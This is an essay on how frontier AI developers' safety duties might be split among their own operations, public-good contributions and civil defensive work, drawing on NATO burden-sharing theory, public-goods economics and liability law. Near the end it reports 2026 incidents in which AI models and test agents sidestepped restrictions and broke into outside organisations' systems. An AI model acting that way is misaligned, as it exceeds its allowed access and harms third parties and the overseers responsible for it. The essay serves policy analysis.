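# How AI Developers' Safety Obligations Could Be Divided Between Their Own Business and Public Goods

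## What is being divided, and into which kinds of contribution

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Their models can cause harm through accidents, misuse, and slower effects on work and public life. What such a company owes for safety is hard to specify because the word covers three quite different kinds of activity. A developer can make its own models and operations safe. It can pay for safety work that anyone can use, such as research, standards and testing. It can also do civil or defensive work for society at large, outside the armed forces, such as protecting hospital software or helping to prepare for epidemics.

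Sorting contributions under these headings is a way of analysing the question, loosely modelled on how allied countries argue over their shares of a common defence. No known law or agreement requires developers to divide their efforts this way.

The closest existing text is probably the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores companies against those commitments, which include testing models for severe risks, advancing safety research, and supporting AI that helps with "society's greatest challenges", such as cyber threats. These items match the three headings fairly well. But the commitments don't specify how much of each a company should do, or whether doing a lot of one allows it to do less of another.

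Other proposals are narrower and divide only a lab's computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) looks at how a single lab splits it among capability research, safety research and paying customers. The paper also describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to set minimum shares for customers and for transparent safety research. By the paper's reading of one lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of compute spending went to something other than paying customers. But this debate is about where inside a company the resources come from, and a developer could settle it without deciding who outside the company benefits from them.

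### Externalities, public goods and free riding

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Public Goods* illustrates the cost with the stock example of a factory whose smoke reaches people who bought nothing from it, and the benefit with a beekeeper whose bees pollinate a neighbour's orchard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the AI example of sexual images made of a real person without consent. That person took no part in the sale of the AI system but bears a cost that the system's price does not include. The report adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists a wider range of externalities, including environmental pressure on local communities, the displacement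 of workers and artists, and systemic risk from rapid development.

An unsafe product can harm both its buyers and third parties, but only the harm to third parties is an externality. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a 2018 Volkswagen recall over faulty brake parts. A brake failure can injure the driver, who bought the car and can buy a different make next time, or a pedestrian, who had no say in the purchase. Market pressure gives the driver some protection. It is doubtful that it protects AI customers even that much, since few of them can judge how safe a complex model is.

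A public good is something one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which nobody can easily exclude others. Economists call these properties non-rivalry and non-excludability. If Bob pays for a streetlight, his neighbour Sally walks home in the light too, and Bob has no less of it. Similarly, any rival can apply a published safety method without using it up. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the product of a joint venture on AI safety research as "essentially a public good". It suggests that exploratory research of this kind is in short supply because the costs come up front and much of the gain goes to others.

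*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) points out that inputs such as computing power, research funding and skilled staff are rivalrous and excludable, whereas the knowledge they produce is often neither. Secrecy or patents can restrict that knowledge for a while.

A club good falls between private and public goods. Members can share it without using it up, but they can keep it from everyone else, and a cinema is the usual example. In AI, a private channel through which labs exchanged unpublished safety research would be a club good, because members would learn from each other while outsiders, such as a university or a small start-up, would not have access. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* thought that the Forum, an industry body, might be well placed to run such a channel,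 but acknowledged that the full agreement it had brokered among labs was not public.

The safety training a company does before selling access to a model also looks like a club good. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to several competing firms. The provider's safety training benefits every firm that pays, while any further training by a firm benefits only that firm. Because the provider has to bargain with each firm over the fee, it collects only part of the value its safety spending creates, and so it may spend too little. The model covers everyday failures such as toxic output or unqualified advice, not catastrophic risks, but it suggests that the shortfall arises even without harm to third parties.

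A good can move between these categories. Radio broadcasts were a public good until broadcasters found ways to exclude people who had not paid. A safety finding is a club good while it circulates among a few labs and becomes a public good once it is published, so to some extent a developer chooses which kind it produces.

Free riding means benefiting from a shared good while leaving others to pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a numerical example about a radio station, which also applies to two developers and a shared test for dangerous model behaviour. If each developer values the test at 100 and it costs 150 to build, splitting the cost leaves each 25 ahead. If only one pays, it loses 50 and the other gains 100. Each is therefore better off not paying, whatever the other does. So neither pays, the test isn't built, and both miss the gain of 25 they would have had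 by splitting the cost.

Strictly speaking, free riding requires someone to do work that others then benefit from, and in that case nobody does. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) uses the example of training data that makes models safer. A developer that takes the time to collect such data plausibly falls behind rivals that don't, though according to the paper this depends on how much customers care about safety.

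The textbook result may not fully apply to an industry with only a handful of frontier developers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Free Rider Problem* notes that when contributors are few and the good is important, paying may serve a contributor's own interest. In the example above, a developer that valued the test at 200 would build it alone and come out 50 ahead. Underprovision therefore does not follow from the definition of a public good and has to be checked case by case.

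### Three kinds of contribution, and six cases

A developer's own-operations duty is to make its own models, training runs, tests and deployments safe. This is roughly what Askell and colleagues call responsible development: testing systems during development, studying their likely social effects before release, and being willing to delay a release or drop a project. A public-good contribution is money, computing power, data or staff that a developer gives to safety work whose results others can use. A non-military role is civil or defensive work for society, as distinct from supplying armed forces.

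Philosophers who write on free riding distinguish giving up resources, as a volunteer soldier does, from restraining oneself, as a factory does when it limits its pollution. Contributions to public goods are of the first kind. Much of a developer's duty in its own operations is restraint, which is easy to overlook in accounting because delaying a release for six weeks may cost the developer a great deal and never appear in a safety budget.

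A rough test for telling the headings apart is to imagine that the developer stops training models and withdraws the ones it has. Most of the need for own-operations work would disappear, but other developers would still need good safety methods, and hospitals would still need protection from attackers.

| Case | Heading | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing one's own model | Own-operations duty | The risk comes from the developer's own product |
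| Securing the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) | Own-operations duty | A thief could run the model without its safeguards |
| Publishing a safety method | Public-good contribution | Other developers can apply it |
| Funding a university group | Public-good contribution, if the group is free to publish | If the funder keeps the results, it has bought research for itself |
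| Giving hospitals a defensive cyber tool | Non-military role | It protects a civil service, whoever the attacker is |
| Selling a model to an army | None of the three | The buyer is an armed force, and it pays |

Securing the weights does not count here as a "public-good contribution", because that heading covers only what a developer hands over for others to use. Security does mostly protect people outside the company, and *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* explicitly calls the safety of AI systems a public good, which seems right in the economist's sense. But if the heading covered everything that benefits the public, almost any precaution could count, and a developer could meet its outside obligations by doing what it had to do anyway.

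A published method is the clearest case of work that belongs both to the developer's own operations and to its contributions to others. Take reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Tsoy lists it among the methods that can reduce toxic output and unqualified advice. It also made chatbots much more useful to paying customers. Blomquist and colleagues call this safety-capability entanglement, meaning that some safety work makes systems more capable and some needs capable systems to begin with. The developer would probably have done the research for its product anyway, so the research belongs with its own operations. Publishing the method is the contribution to others, and the developer gives up its lead over rivals by doing so. But publishing is not always a pure gain for safety, since publishing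 a method that improves capability also spreads that capability.

The hospital tool can also fall under two headings. If the attackers are using the developer's own model, the developer is partly fixing a problem it helped cause, and that part looks like own-operations work. It also matters whether the tool is really a gift. When *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scores work on society's problems, it requires more than funding and requires that public benefit, rather than commercial gain, drive the initiative. A free trial that turns into a subscription would probably fail that second requirement.

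The army sale falls outside the scheme by definition, although a developer might call it a contribution to a public good because national defence is economists' favourite example of one. The army pays, as any customer does, and the developer gives up nothing unless it sells below the going price. Defence is also a public good only within one country, and people elsewhere may regard the same capability as a threat. None of this makes such a sale wrong, and the developer still has the same duty to make the model it sells safe.

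### What kind of obligation, and on what grounds

"Obligation" here can mean a legal duty, which a court or regulator can enforce. It can also mean a voluntary promise, which binds a company because the company made it, though often the only penalty for breaking it is embarrassment. A moral obligation can hold without any law or promise. Collins, in *Distributing States' Duties*, takes a duty to be a moral reason "with high weight or presumptive power". She writes about states, which she treats as agents because they have procedures for making decisions and acting on them, but companies have such procedures too.

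Frontier developers are already subject to a mixture of laws and voluntary commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites both kinds, including California's Senate Bill 53, a law on large AI developers, and the safety commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. It also cites the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which falls between the two because signing it is optional but complying with the AI Act behind it is mandatory.

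Statements of purpose are weaker than any of these because they don't commit a company to any particular action. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites Anthropic's description of itself as dedicated to reliable systems and to research on AI's risks, and a line in OpenAI's Charter expressing concern about a competitive race. It contrasts both with the commercial incentive to beat rivals.

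A moral obligation needs some ground, and the debate over who should pay for climate action supplies most of the candidates. Mittiga (2019), in *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action*, gives the three principles on which climate ethicists have largely converged, and promising makes a fourth ground. Applied to AI they come out as follows:

- Causing the risk: a developer that creates a danger by training or releasing a model should pay to reduce it, in proportion to its part in it.
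- Profiting from it: a company that gains from risky development should pay to the extent that it has gained, even if others did the developing.
- Being able to reduce it: those with the most means to lower the risk should do more.
- Having promised: a developer that has publicly undertaken to do something should do it.

The same grounds can later help to compute shares, but their weights are not fixed. Collins adapts an example from the philosopher David Miller in which a mountaineer is hurt and someone has to help him down. If the injury is serious, the strongest member of the team should go, in case the injured climber needs carrying. If it is slight, perhaps his closest friend should. If one of the team caused the injury, that person may be the right one to go. Several grounds that are each too weak to create a duty alone can also combine to create one when they apply to the same person.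 Collins suggests that we can perhaps ask someone who is to blame to bear a greater burden than someone who is merely capable.

Ability is the hardest ground to apply to developers, because it supports some obligations much better than others. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) assumes that frontier developers are best placed to improve safety practices, since they employ many of the leading researchers, can give them unrestricted access to models, and pay far more than other institutions. (It also assumes that developers' incentives are out of line with the public interest, so their ability doesn't show that they are willing.) These advantages are a good reason to look to developers for better safety methods, but a much weaker reason to look to them for epidemic preparedness. Many rich companies that have never trained a frontier model could help with that just as well, so the case for singling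 out AI developers has to rest on cause, profit or promise.

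## How AI risk differs from defence and other security goods

Military allies have argued for decades over who should pay for their common defence, and economists have a good theory of how the costs fall on each of them. The theory applies only partly to AI, mainly because a developer that neglects safety adds to the danger, rather than just leaving a gap in the defence as an ally that neglects its army does.

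### Why the largest ally tends to pay most

In the mid-1960s the United States was paying far more than its share of NATO's costs, even though the Soviet Union threatened it less than it threatened the other members. Zeckhauser, in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, recalls this as the background to an assignment he shared with the economist Mancur Olson at the RAND Corporation. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) argued that national self-interest could explain the imbalance, which some observers had put down to American virtue or European irresponsibility.

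Their model treats defence as a public good among the allies. Each country gets its allies' protection free, so it takes that protection into account when deciding how much defence to buy. They illustrate this with two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose that on its own Big would buy 10 units of defence and Little would buy 4. If they bought the same amounts as allies, they would have 14 units, and neither would think the last few worth the money. Big cuts back until the total is 10. That is still far more than Little would have bought for itself, so Little buys none and Big pays for the defence that protects them both equally.

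That is the extreme case. Free protection leaves Little with spare money, and it will probably spend some of it on more defence. So a small ally usually pays something, but less than its proportional share.

The alliance also buys too little in total. Each ally stops buying when its own benefit from one more unit equals the cost (MB = MC). The best total for the alliance is where the members' combined benefit from one more unit equals its cost (MB₁ + MB₂ + … = MC). Say an eleventh unit costs 100 and is worth 90 to Big and 30 to Little. Together they value it at 120, but neither will buy it alone. If Big paid 75 and Little paid 25, both would gain. Olson and Zeckhauser therefore recommended that allies split the cost of each additional unit in proportion to how much they benefit from it. They drew no moral conclusion about small countries and thought lecturing them would be inappropriate and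 ineffective.

Their data for 1964 fit the prediction fairly well. Of the 14 members they compared, the United States had the largest economy and spent the largest share of it on defence, at 9.0 percent of gross national product. Luxembourg had the smallest economy and spent 1.7 percent. Across all 14, the rank correlation between economic size and the share spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly. This is a moderate correlation in a small sample, with large exceptions such as Portugal, which had the second-smallest economy but spent the second-largest share.

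Members split the costs of shared depots and pipelines by negotiated percentages. There the pattern was reversed, and smaller members paid larger shares of their income (a correlation of −0.54). Olson and Zeckhauser took this as support for cost-sharing, but they acknowledge that small allies had other reasons to pay, since the facilities stood in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries.

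Portugal is an exception that helped to change the theory. It was fighting an independence movement in its colony Angola, and the troops it raised served that purpose whether or not they also helped NATO. Olson and Zeckhauser conceded that such private benefits give allies a reason to spend more, and even suggested that an alliance whose members distrusted one another might end up with larger forces than a harmonious one.

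Later economists made private benefits central. In the joint-product model, which Sandler and Murdoch (2000), in *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond*, applied to NATO, defence spending buys several things at once:

- Deterrence, which is fully public. A threat of nuclear retaliation can cover eighteen allies as well as fifteen.
- Protection if war breaks out, which is only partly public. Troops that guard one stretch of border are not guarding another.
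- Benefits that only the spender gets, such as Britain's garrison in the Falkland Islands.

The more of an ally's spending goes on the last two, the less it can rely on others, and the less its share of the burden should depend on its size. Sandler and Murdoch argue that this happened after 1967, when NATO stopped relying on immediate nuclear retaliation and planned to answer an attack in measured steps. That plan needed conventional troops from every member, and an ally without them might invite attack. For 1990 to 1999 they found no evidence that large allies were bearing part of small allies' share of the burden, although they expected that pattern to return.

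It has not returned in any simple form. Bayer (2026), in *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP*, reports NATO's estimates of core defence spending for 2026. Lithuania is at 5.33 percent of GDP, Estonia at 5.1, Latvia at 4.92 and Poland at 4.68, against 3.17 for the United States and 2.22 for France. The European members and Canada together are at 2.53 percent, so the largest ally still pays more than the average of the rest, but the small countries nearest to Russia pay the most. Fear of a neighbour seems to matter more than size here, which both versions of the theory allow for. (Sandler and Murdoch had thought the Baltic states "have little to offer NATO and are unlikely entrants". All three are now members and head the list.)

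### How NATO divides its members' contributions

Allies contribute mainly by maintaining their own forces, paying into common funds, and preparing their civilian infrastructure and population for a crisis. In NATO's *The Hague Summit Declaration* (2025), members committed to spending 5 percent of GDP a year by 2035, with "at least" 3.5 percent for core defence and "up to" 1.5 percent for related purposes such as protecting critical infrastructure, defending networks and civil preparedness. Because the first figure is a minimum and the second a maximum, an ally can't make up for a shortfall in core defence by spending more on civil preparedness. Spain negotiated an exemption, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026).

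The 3.5 percent has a detailed definition. NATO (2026) counts payments for a country's own armed forces, other allies' forces, and the needs of the alliance as a whole. Spending on police and coastguards counts only in proportion to the personnel who have military training and equipment and could realistically deploy abroad under military command. Civil defence does not count as core spending.

Common funding comes under the 3.5 percent, and in 2025 it was about €4.6 billion, less than half a percent of the allies' defence spending. NATO has since raised the ceiling to €6.5 billion for 2027 (NATO 2026). The United States pays about 14.9 percent of these funds under an agreed formula, as CSIS notes, although it accounts for about 57 percent of all NATO defence spending in 2026. This looks like a modern version of the depots and pipelines. When the allies agree on percentages in advance, the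 largest ally pays a much smaller share.

The 1.5 percent goal is much less clearly defined. Atlantic Council's *NATO needs to define the substance of its 1.5 percent pledge* estimates it at roughly $825 billion a year across the alliance and calls for categories that make it "neither unattainable nor already met". Official NATO figures do not track progress towards the goal, according to *Defence Spending* (2026) from the Estonian research centre ICDS. Estonia's prime minister has said his country already meets it.

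Even the well-defined part needs checking. Early estimates showed every ally with armed forces meeting the previous 2 percent target in 2025. The revised figures, which ICDS says are based on actual spending rather than plans, show that Albania, Slovenia and the Czech Republic fell short.

An ally's forces correspond loosely to a developer's own operations, common funding to its public-good contributions, and civil preparedness to its non-military role. The first pairing is the weakest because Polish tanks protect Germany as well as Poland, so Poland can reasonably present them as a contribution to its allies. A developer that tests its own model is mostly protecting other people from harm that it might cause.

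### How separate efforts add up

Olson and Zeckhauser assumed that one ally's unit of defence is as good as another's, so that only the total matters. This is one of several possible aggregation rules, meaning rules for how individual efforts combine into overall protection. The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out the main alternatives in the 1980s, and Scott Barrett later applied them to global problems in his book *Why Cooperate?*. AI Impacts (2016), a research group, summarises Barrett's version:

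- Under a sum rule, protection depends on everyone's total effort. Climate change is the usual example, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from.
- Under a best-effort rule, one success is enough. If one country deflects an asteroid, it has saved the others too.
- Under a weakest-link rule, protection is only as good as the poorest effort. A disease that survives in one country can spread again to the rest.

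Different parts of AI safety fall under different rules. Blomquist and colleagues place shared testing standards under the sum rule because they need many contributors. They place basic safety measures and monitoring under the weakest-link rule because unsafe development anywhere can endanger everyone. They place breakthroughs, such as a method for formally verifying a system's behaviour, under the best-effort rule.

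The choice of rule matters most for accidents. Suppose three developers have yearly risks of a serious accident of 1, 1 and 10 percent. These numbers are invented, since nobody can measure such risks precisely. If the risks are independent, the chance of a year without an accident is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90, or about 88.2 percent, so the chance of at least one accident is about 11.8 percent.

| Change | Combined yearly risk |
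|---|---|
| None | 11.8% |
| The first developer halves its risk | 11.3% |
| The first developer eliminates its risk | 10.9% |
| The third developer halves its risk | 6.9% |
| All three cut their risk by a quarter | 8.9% |

Halving the third developer's risk lowers the combined risk eleven times as much as halving the first's. Even if both careful developers became perfectly safe, the combined risk would still be 10 percent. A large, conscientious member of an alliance can make up for a negligent one by buying more defence, but a careful AI developer can't make up for a careless one, at least not by working on its own models.

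This is close to a weakest-link rule, but the first developer's improvement makes a small difference, whereas under a strict weakest-link rule it would make none. Small, independent risks roughly add up, so cutting half a percentage point is worth about the same whichever developer does it. The third developer matters more because it has more risk to remove, and it can probably remove the first few points more cheaply than a careful firm can remove its last half-point. But independence is a strong assumption. If all the accidents would have the same cause, such as a flaw in a training method that everyone uses, and that cause led to accidents at the safer firms only when it also led to one at the third, the combined risk would be 10 percent and the rule would be strictly weakest-link.

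As the last row of the table shows, the first developer would reduce the combined risk much more by publishing a technique that cut every developer's risk by a quarter than by eliminating its own risk. Discovering the technique is a best-effort problem, because one discovery is enough. Getting developers to use it is closer to a weakest-link problem. If only the two careful firms adopted it, the combined risk would still be 11.3 percent.

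### Testing the differences

The most important difference from defence is that the contributors are the source of the danger. Sandler and Murdoch describe three square countries in a row. Separately they guard twelve sides, but as allies they guard only eight, because the inner borders no longer need protection. Adding a member can make an alliance cheaper to defend, but adding a fourth developer with a 1 percent risk to the three above raises the combined risk from 11.8 to 12.7 percent.

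There are military exceptions, since a badly defended ally can invite an attack and an ally's weapons can alarm the other members. But if Luxembourg disbanded its army, the alliance would lose very little and no new enemy would appear. Pollution is a better comparison for AI accidents than defence is. Some of a developer's obligations also fit another of Barrett's categories, mutual restraint, in which the good consists of everyone refraining from something, such as using nuclear weapons. In his table, such goods need no cost-sharing but are hard to enforce. That seems right for delaying an unsafe release, though testing and security cost money.

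Spending is therefore a poor measure of what a developer contributes. A firm with very risky models may have to spend heavily just to become as safe as its competitors, yet under NATO-style accounting it would look like the most generous member.

Unlike defence, some AI risk involves no adversary. Deterrence, the most clearly public product of military spending, works by changing an enemy's mind, so it has no counterpart in preventing accidents such as those caused by a flawed training run. This difference is limited, however, because plenty of AI harm does involve hostile people, and the boundary between accidents and hostile acts is not always clear. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents under test broke into the systems of outside organisations although no enemy had sent them. A system that actively works around its safeguards resembles an adversary in some ways, but it is much less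 clear that anyone could deter it, as opposed to containing it or training it differently.

The joint-product model offers a partial parallel to the entanglement of safety and capabilities. Blomquist and colleagues try to sort safety work by whether it can be separated from capabilities work. They count monitoring tools, incident-response plans, shutdown mechanisms and access controls as separable, and reliability improvements and methods for supervising more capable systems as entangled. The sorting is rough, since evaluation appears in both lists, depending on whether it needs sophisticated AI reasoning. Blomquist and colleagues also warn of "safety-washing", where developers describe advances in capability as safety work.

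Based on the joint-product model, we would tentatively expect developers to fund entangled work fairly readily and separable work less so. Customers pay for reliable systems, so a developer gets a private return on reliability, much as Portugal did on its troops, but nobody pays extra for a good incident-response plan. If that is right, entanglement partly solves the problem of underfunding. However, entangled work may also make an AI system more capable, and a more capable system may be more dangerous to everyone, including through the developer's competitors once they learn how it works. Portugal's case has no close equivalent to this problem, since its troops in Angola did not make the Soviet Union more dangerous to Belgium.

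Entanglement also makes contributions harder to count. NATO has a useful precedent for activities that are partly civil and partly military, such as airfields and weather services. It counts only the military component, and only if an ally can identify or estimate it. A similar rule for AI research would credit a developer with the part of a project that it would not have needed for its product. This would be harder to estimate than the military component of an airfield, because the same experiment can serve both the product and the public good.

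Whether protection is easier to observe in defence than in AI depends partly on whether one looks at effort or results. Outsiders can measure effort by counting soldiers and aircraft, or by comparing the spending figures NATO has published under a common definition since 1963. Nobody can directly observe how much deterrence that effort produces, since the absence of an attack has many possible explanations.

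AI developers lack even the common measure of effort that defence has, and a clean record is weak evidence that a developer is safe. A firm with a 1 percent yearly risk of a serious accident has about a 95 percent chance of avoiding one for five years, and a firm with a 10 percent risk has a 59 percent chance. Five years without a serious accident is the most likely outcome for both, so an outsider would learn little from it about which firm is riskier. Smaller failures and near misses would be more informative, but a firm can hide many of them. Defence contributions are also hard to judge, but much less so.

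The last claimed difference, that firms rather than states hold the means of protection, affects the theory more than one might expect. In Olson and Zeckhauser's model, the largest ally pays most because it values the common good most. A state values defence because its citizens would suffer in a war. A firm's interest in safety depends on what its owners could lose. That loss can't exceed what the firm is worth, and may be a small part of the damage if most of it falls on strangers. Size may still have some effect, because a large developer has more revenue and reputation at stake than a small one. But there is no good reason to expect the largest developer to take on the burden as the United States did.

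Developers are also competitors. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that firms in a concentrated industry gain when a rival goes bankrupt, while an alliance loses when a member drops out. Frontier developers would all benefit from a rival's safety research, but they would also benefit if that rival left the market. This probably makes voluntary cost-sharing harder than among allies.

It is easier to make firms contribute to a common good than to make states do so. A national government can tax a company or order it to meet a standard, but there is no world government to compel states, which is why AI Impacts sees international public goods as especially hard to supply. A government has this power over companies only within its own borders, and the advantage would shrink if governments took over AI development themselves. AI Impacts was mainly analysing that situation, and it expected governments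 to race each other and some to try to keep the benefits of a very powerful system for their own country.

### Where AI risk does look like defence

Model theft is the clearest case. A developer's weights are valuable to criminals and hostile states, who can choose their target and respond to its defences. Suppose the three developers above have equally useful models, and an attacker gets one attempt, with a 1 percent chance of success against the first or second developer and a 10 percent chance against the third. The attacker will choose the third. Halving the third developer's vulnerability cuts the risk from 10 to 5 percent, while halving the first's leaves it unchanged. Sandler and Murdoch describe the same weak-link problem in NATO after 1967, and Barrett lists securing nuclear materials as a weakest-link problem.

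An attacker who can choose among developers also makes their risks depend on each other. If the first two developers tighten their security, the attacker may turn to the third. Better accident prevention at one firm doesn't push accidents onto another. But the models are unlikely to be equally useful, and a thief may accept a lower chance of success to get the best one. In that case, the leading developer, which also has the most to lose, needs the strongest protection.

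Protecting hospitals or power grids from cyberattacks resembles defence for similar reasons. There is an attacker who might be deterred, and states have intelligence services and police forces that no company can match. Protecting networks and critical infrastructure is already part of NATO's 1.5 percent. A developer that helps with this acts much like an ally contributing forces, as long as the attackers aren't using the developer's own model. Even with theft, the comparison is incomplete, because the developer built the thing worth stealing, while a country does not usually create the territory it asks its allies to defend.

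### AI safety as a global public good

If accidents resemble pollution and theft resembles an attack, one concept may not suit both. A March 2025 paper by Blomquist and fifteen colleagues examined the concept most often proposed, a global public good. They came from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and other institutions, including two Chinese universities. The paper recommends a research agenda but no particular policy.

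People who call AI safety a global public good mean different things by it. A statement from a 2024 meeting of scientists in Venice applied the term to safety protocols and ways of verifying them. The Manhattan Declaration of the same year applied it to scientific understanding of AI. A working report on AI safety as a global public good applied it to governance, and a United Nations advisory body included all of these along with the capacity of poorer countries to develop AI. The definition affects what developers would owe. Publishing research directly provides scientific understanding, but it contributes to the safe behaviour of AI systems only when someone applies the results.

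The paper's main warning is that calling AI safety a global public good may weaken the demands on leading developers and the states that host them, because it suggests that everyone should contribute. These developers and states have most of the power to make AI safe, and there are clear moral arguments for expecting them to act. The paper states that broad cooperation "must not diminish the accountability of leading AI developers".

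This warning seems well founded. In the three-developer example, the third developer could pay generously into a common safety fund, keep its own risk at 10 percent, and claim to be doing its share of a collective task while still causing most of the danger. The warning applies less to problems that no developer caused alone, such as the lack of agreed testing methods. A shared fund may be the right way to address those problems, and there is less individual blame to dilute.

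Blomquist and colleagues also warn that companies may do less safety research if others expect them to share the results. Poorer countries worry that safety requirements will slow their access to a technology whose rules they had little part in writing. The paper compares this with climate negotiations, where similar complaints led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country has some duty, but not the same one. The principle could apply to companies too. A small developer that runs one risky training programme might owe little money to shared research but still have to take as much care over that programme as the largest firm would.

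The authors favour starting locally. Nuclear safety in the United States improved through national rules after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and those improvements later contributed to international standards. Aviation and food safety developed in much the same way. The authors add that the remedy should match the problem, because it wastes effort to seek international agreements on measures that a single organisation can carry out, or to press individual firms where only coordination will work. A developer can therefore start securing its own model weights without waiting for a treaty, while a common standard for reporting accidents requires other developers to agree.

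## Safety in a developer's own products and operations

Securing the weights is one of many precautions that a developer can take without anybody else's agreement. California lists most of the others in Senate Bill 53, whose text AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. The law requires every large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how the company does the following:

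- It decides in advance which capabilities would make a model dangerous, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, and tests for them.
- It adds safeguards to models that have those capabilities, and reviews whether they are adequate before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house.
- It protects unreleased weights from its own staff as well as from outsiders.
- It identifies serious incidents and responds to them.
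- It manages the risk that a model will get around human oversight while the company itself is using it.

The review is usually the most expensive step, because the developer has to delay or drop the release if the safeguards don't hold. If it isn't willing to do that, the earlier steps achieve little.

There is broad agreement on what these obligations should include. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes from American states, the EU and industry. All nine include a published safety framework, risk assessment and measures to reduce risk. Firms are less consistent in practice. CSIS cites a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, which found that only three of seven firms reported substantive tests for capabilities linked to dangers such as bioterrorism.

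A model can cause harm before it is sold, as several incidents in 2026 showed. In June a prototype OpenAI model sidestepped its restrictions during training and got into private files on an Australian government health website, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). In July agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI datasets. *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) describes this as the most notable of a series of break-ins at outside companies. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

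The known damage in the Australian case was small. The information was not sensitive personal data, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications minor. But the organisations affected had not bought anything, so they couldn't have protected themselves by choosing a more careful supplier. OpenAI also failed separately in its response, telling the Australian government only in September, in a message to a generic inbox that staff check once a day. Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* reports that OpenAI later apologised for both the breach and the slow response.

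### Customers and competition

Companies in most industries have some commercial reason to make safe products. Askell and colleagues argue that this incentive works only if the firm knows how safe its product is and customers know too, either before they buy or by seeing what goes wrong afterwards. Customers who prefer safety will then avoid a dangerous product or pay less for it, and its maker's reputation will suffer.

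AI meets these conditions poorly. Developers can't reliably predict how a neural network will fail, so even a well-meaning firm may be overconfident. Waiting to see what goes wrong is a bad way to learn about failures that might be irreversible. Customers also pay mainly for their own safety. A bank will pay more for a model that doesn't leak the bank's data, but it has little reason to pay more for one that refuses to help a stranger attack a power grid.

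Competition can make this worse if being first is valuable. Suppose two equally fast developers are about to release similar systems, and coming first is worth 100 while coming second is worth 40. With an even chance of coming first, each expects 70. A developer that skips its final safety tests is sure to beat a rival that tests fully, but can expect to lose 10 from accidents.

| | The other tests | The other skips tests |
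|---|---|---|
| A developer that tests expects | 70 | 40 |
| A developer that skips tests expects | 90 | 60 |

Each developer does better by skipping tests, whatever the other does. So both skip, and each ends up with 60 instead of 70, while the public gets two undertested systems. Askell and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. They argue that it isn't common in other industries where speed matters, such as pharmaceuticals, because regulation, liability and customers have made drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. In the example above, if skipping tests cost a developer 35 instead of 10, it would expect 65 or 35 from skipping, depending on what the other developer did, and would do better to test in either case.

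Companies have reason to race only if being first gives them an advantage, and it may not. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this often outweighs an early start. They also assume that companies care only about profit, which they call a deliberately pessimistic simplification. Employees and executives have other motives, and these mostly favour caution.

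### Liability, and harm too large to pay for

Liability can make carelessness more expensive. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, America's current default mechanism for governing frontier AI. Tort law almost certainly applies to some AI harms already, but courts or legislatures have yet to decide which.

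The main route to liability at present is negligence, where the victim has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks that this lets developers off too easily. *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a driver who runs over a pedestrian in a large SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car. A court would probably also ask whether a developer ran the standard tests, but not whether it should have built the model. If those tests are inadequate, a developer can release a dangerous model that passes them and owe nothing for the harm it causes.

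Weil would therefore apply strict liability, under which the developer pays even if it took reasonable care. American courts already do this for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. He argues that this would slow AI development only when the expected harm came close to the benefits, and that development ought to slow then. That seems too optimistic, since a developer doesn't collect all the benefits of its product. If an AI system helps find a cure, much of the gain goes to patients and other researchers, and a firm that pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit may be too cautious. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) also favours strict liability, but cites these wider benefits as a reason to keep insurance affordable.

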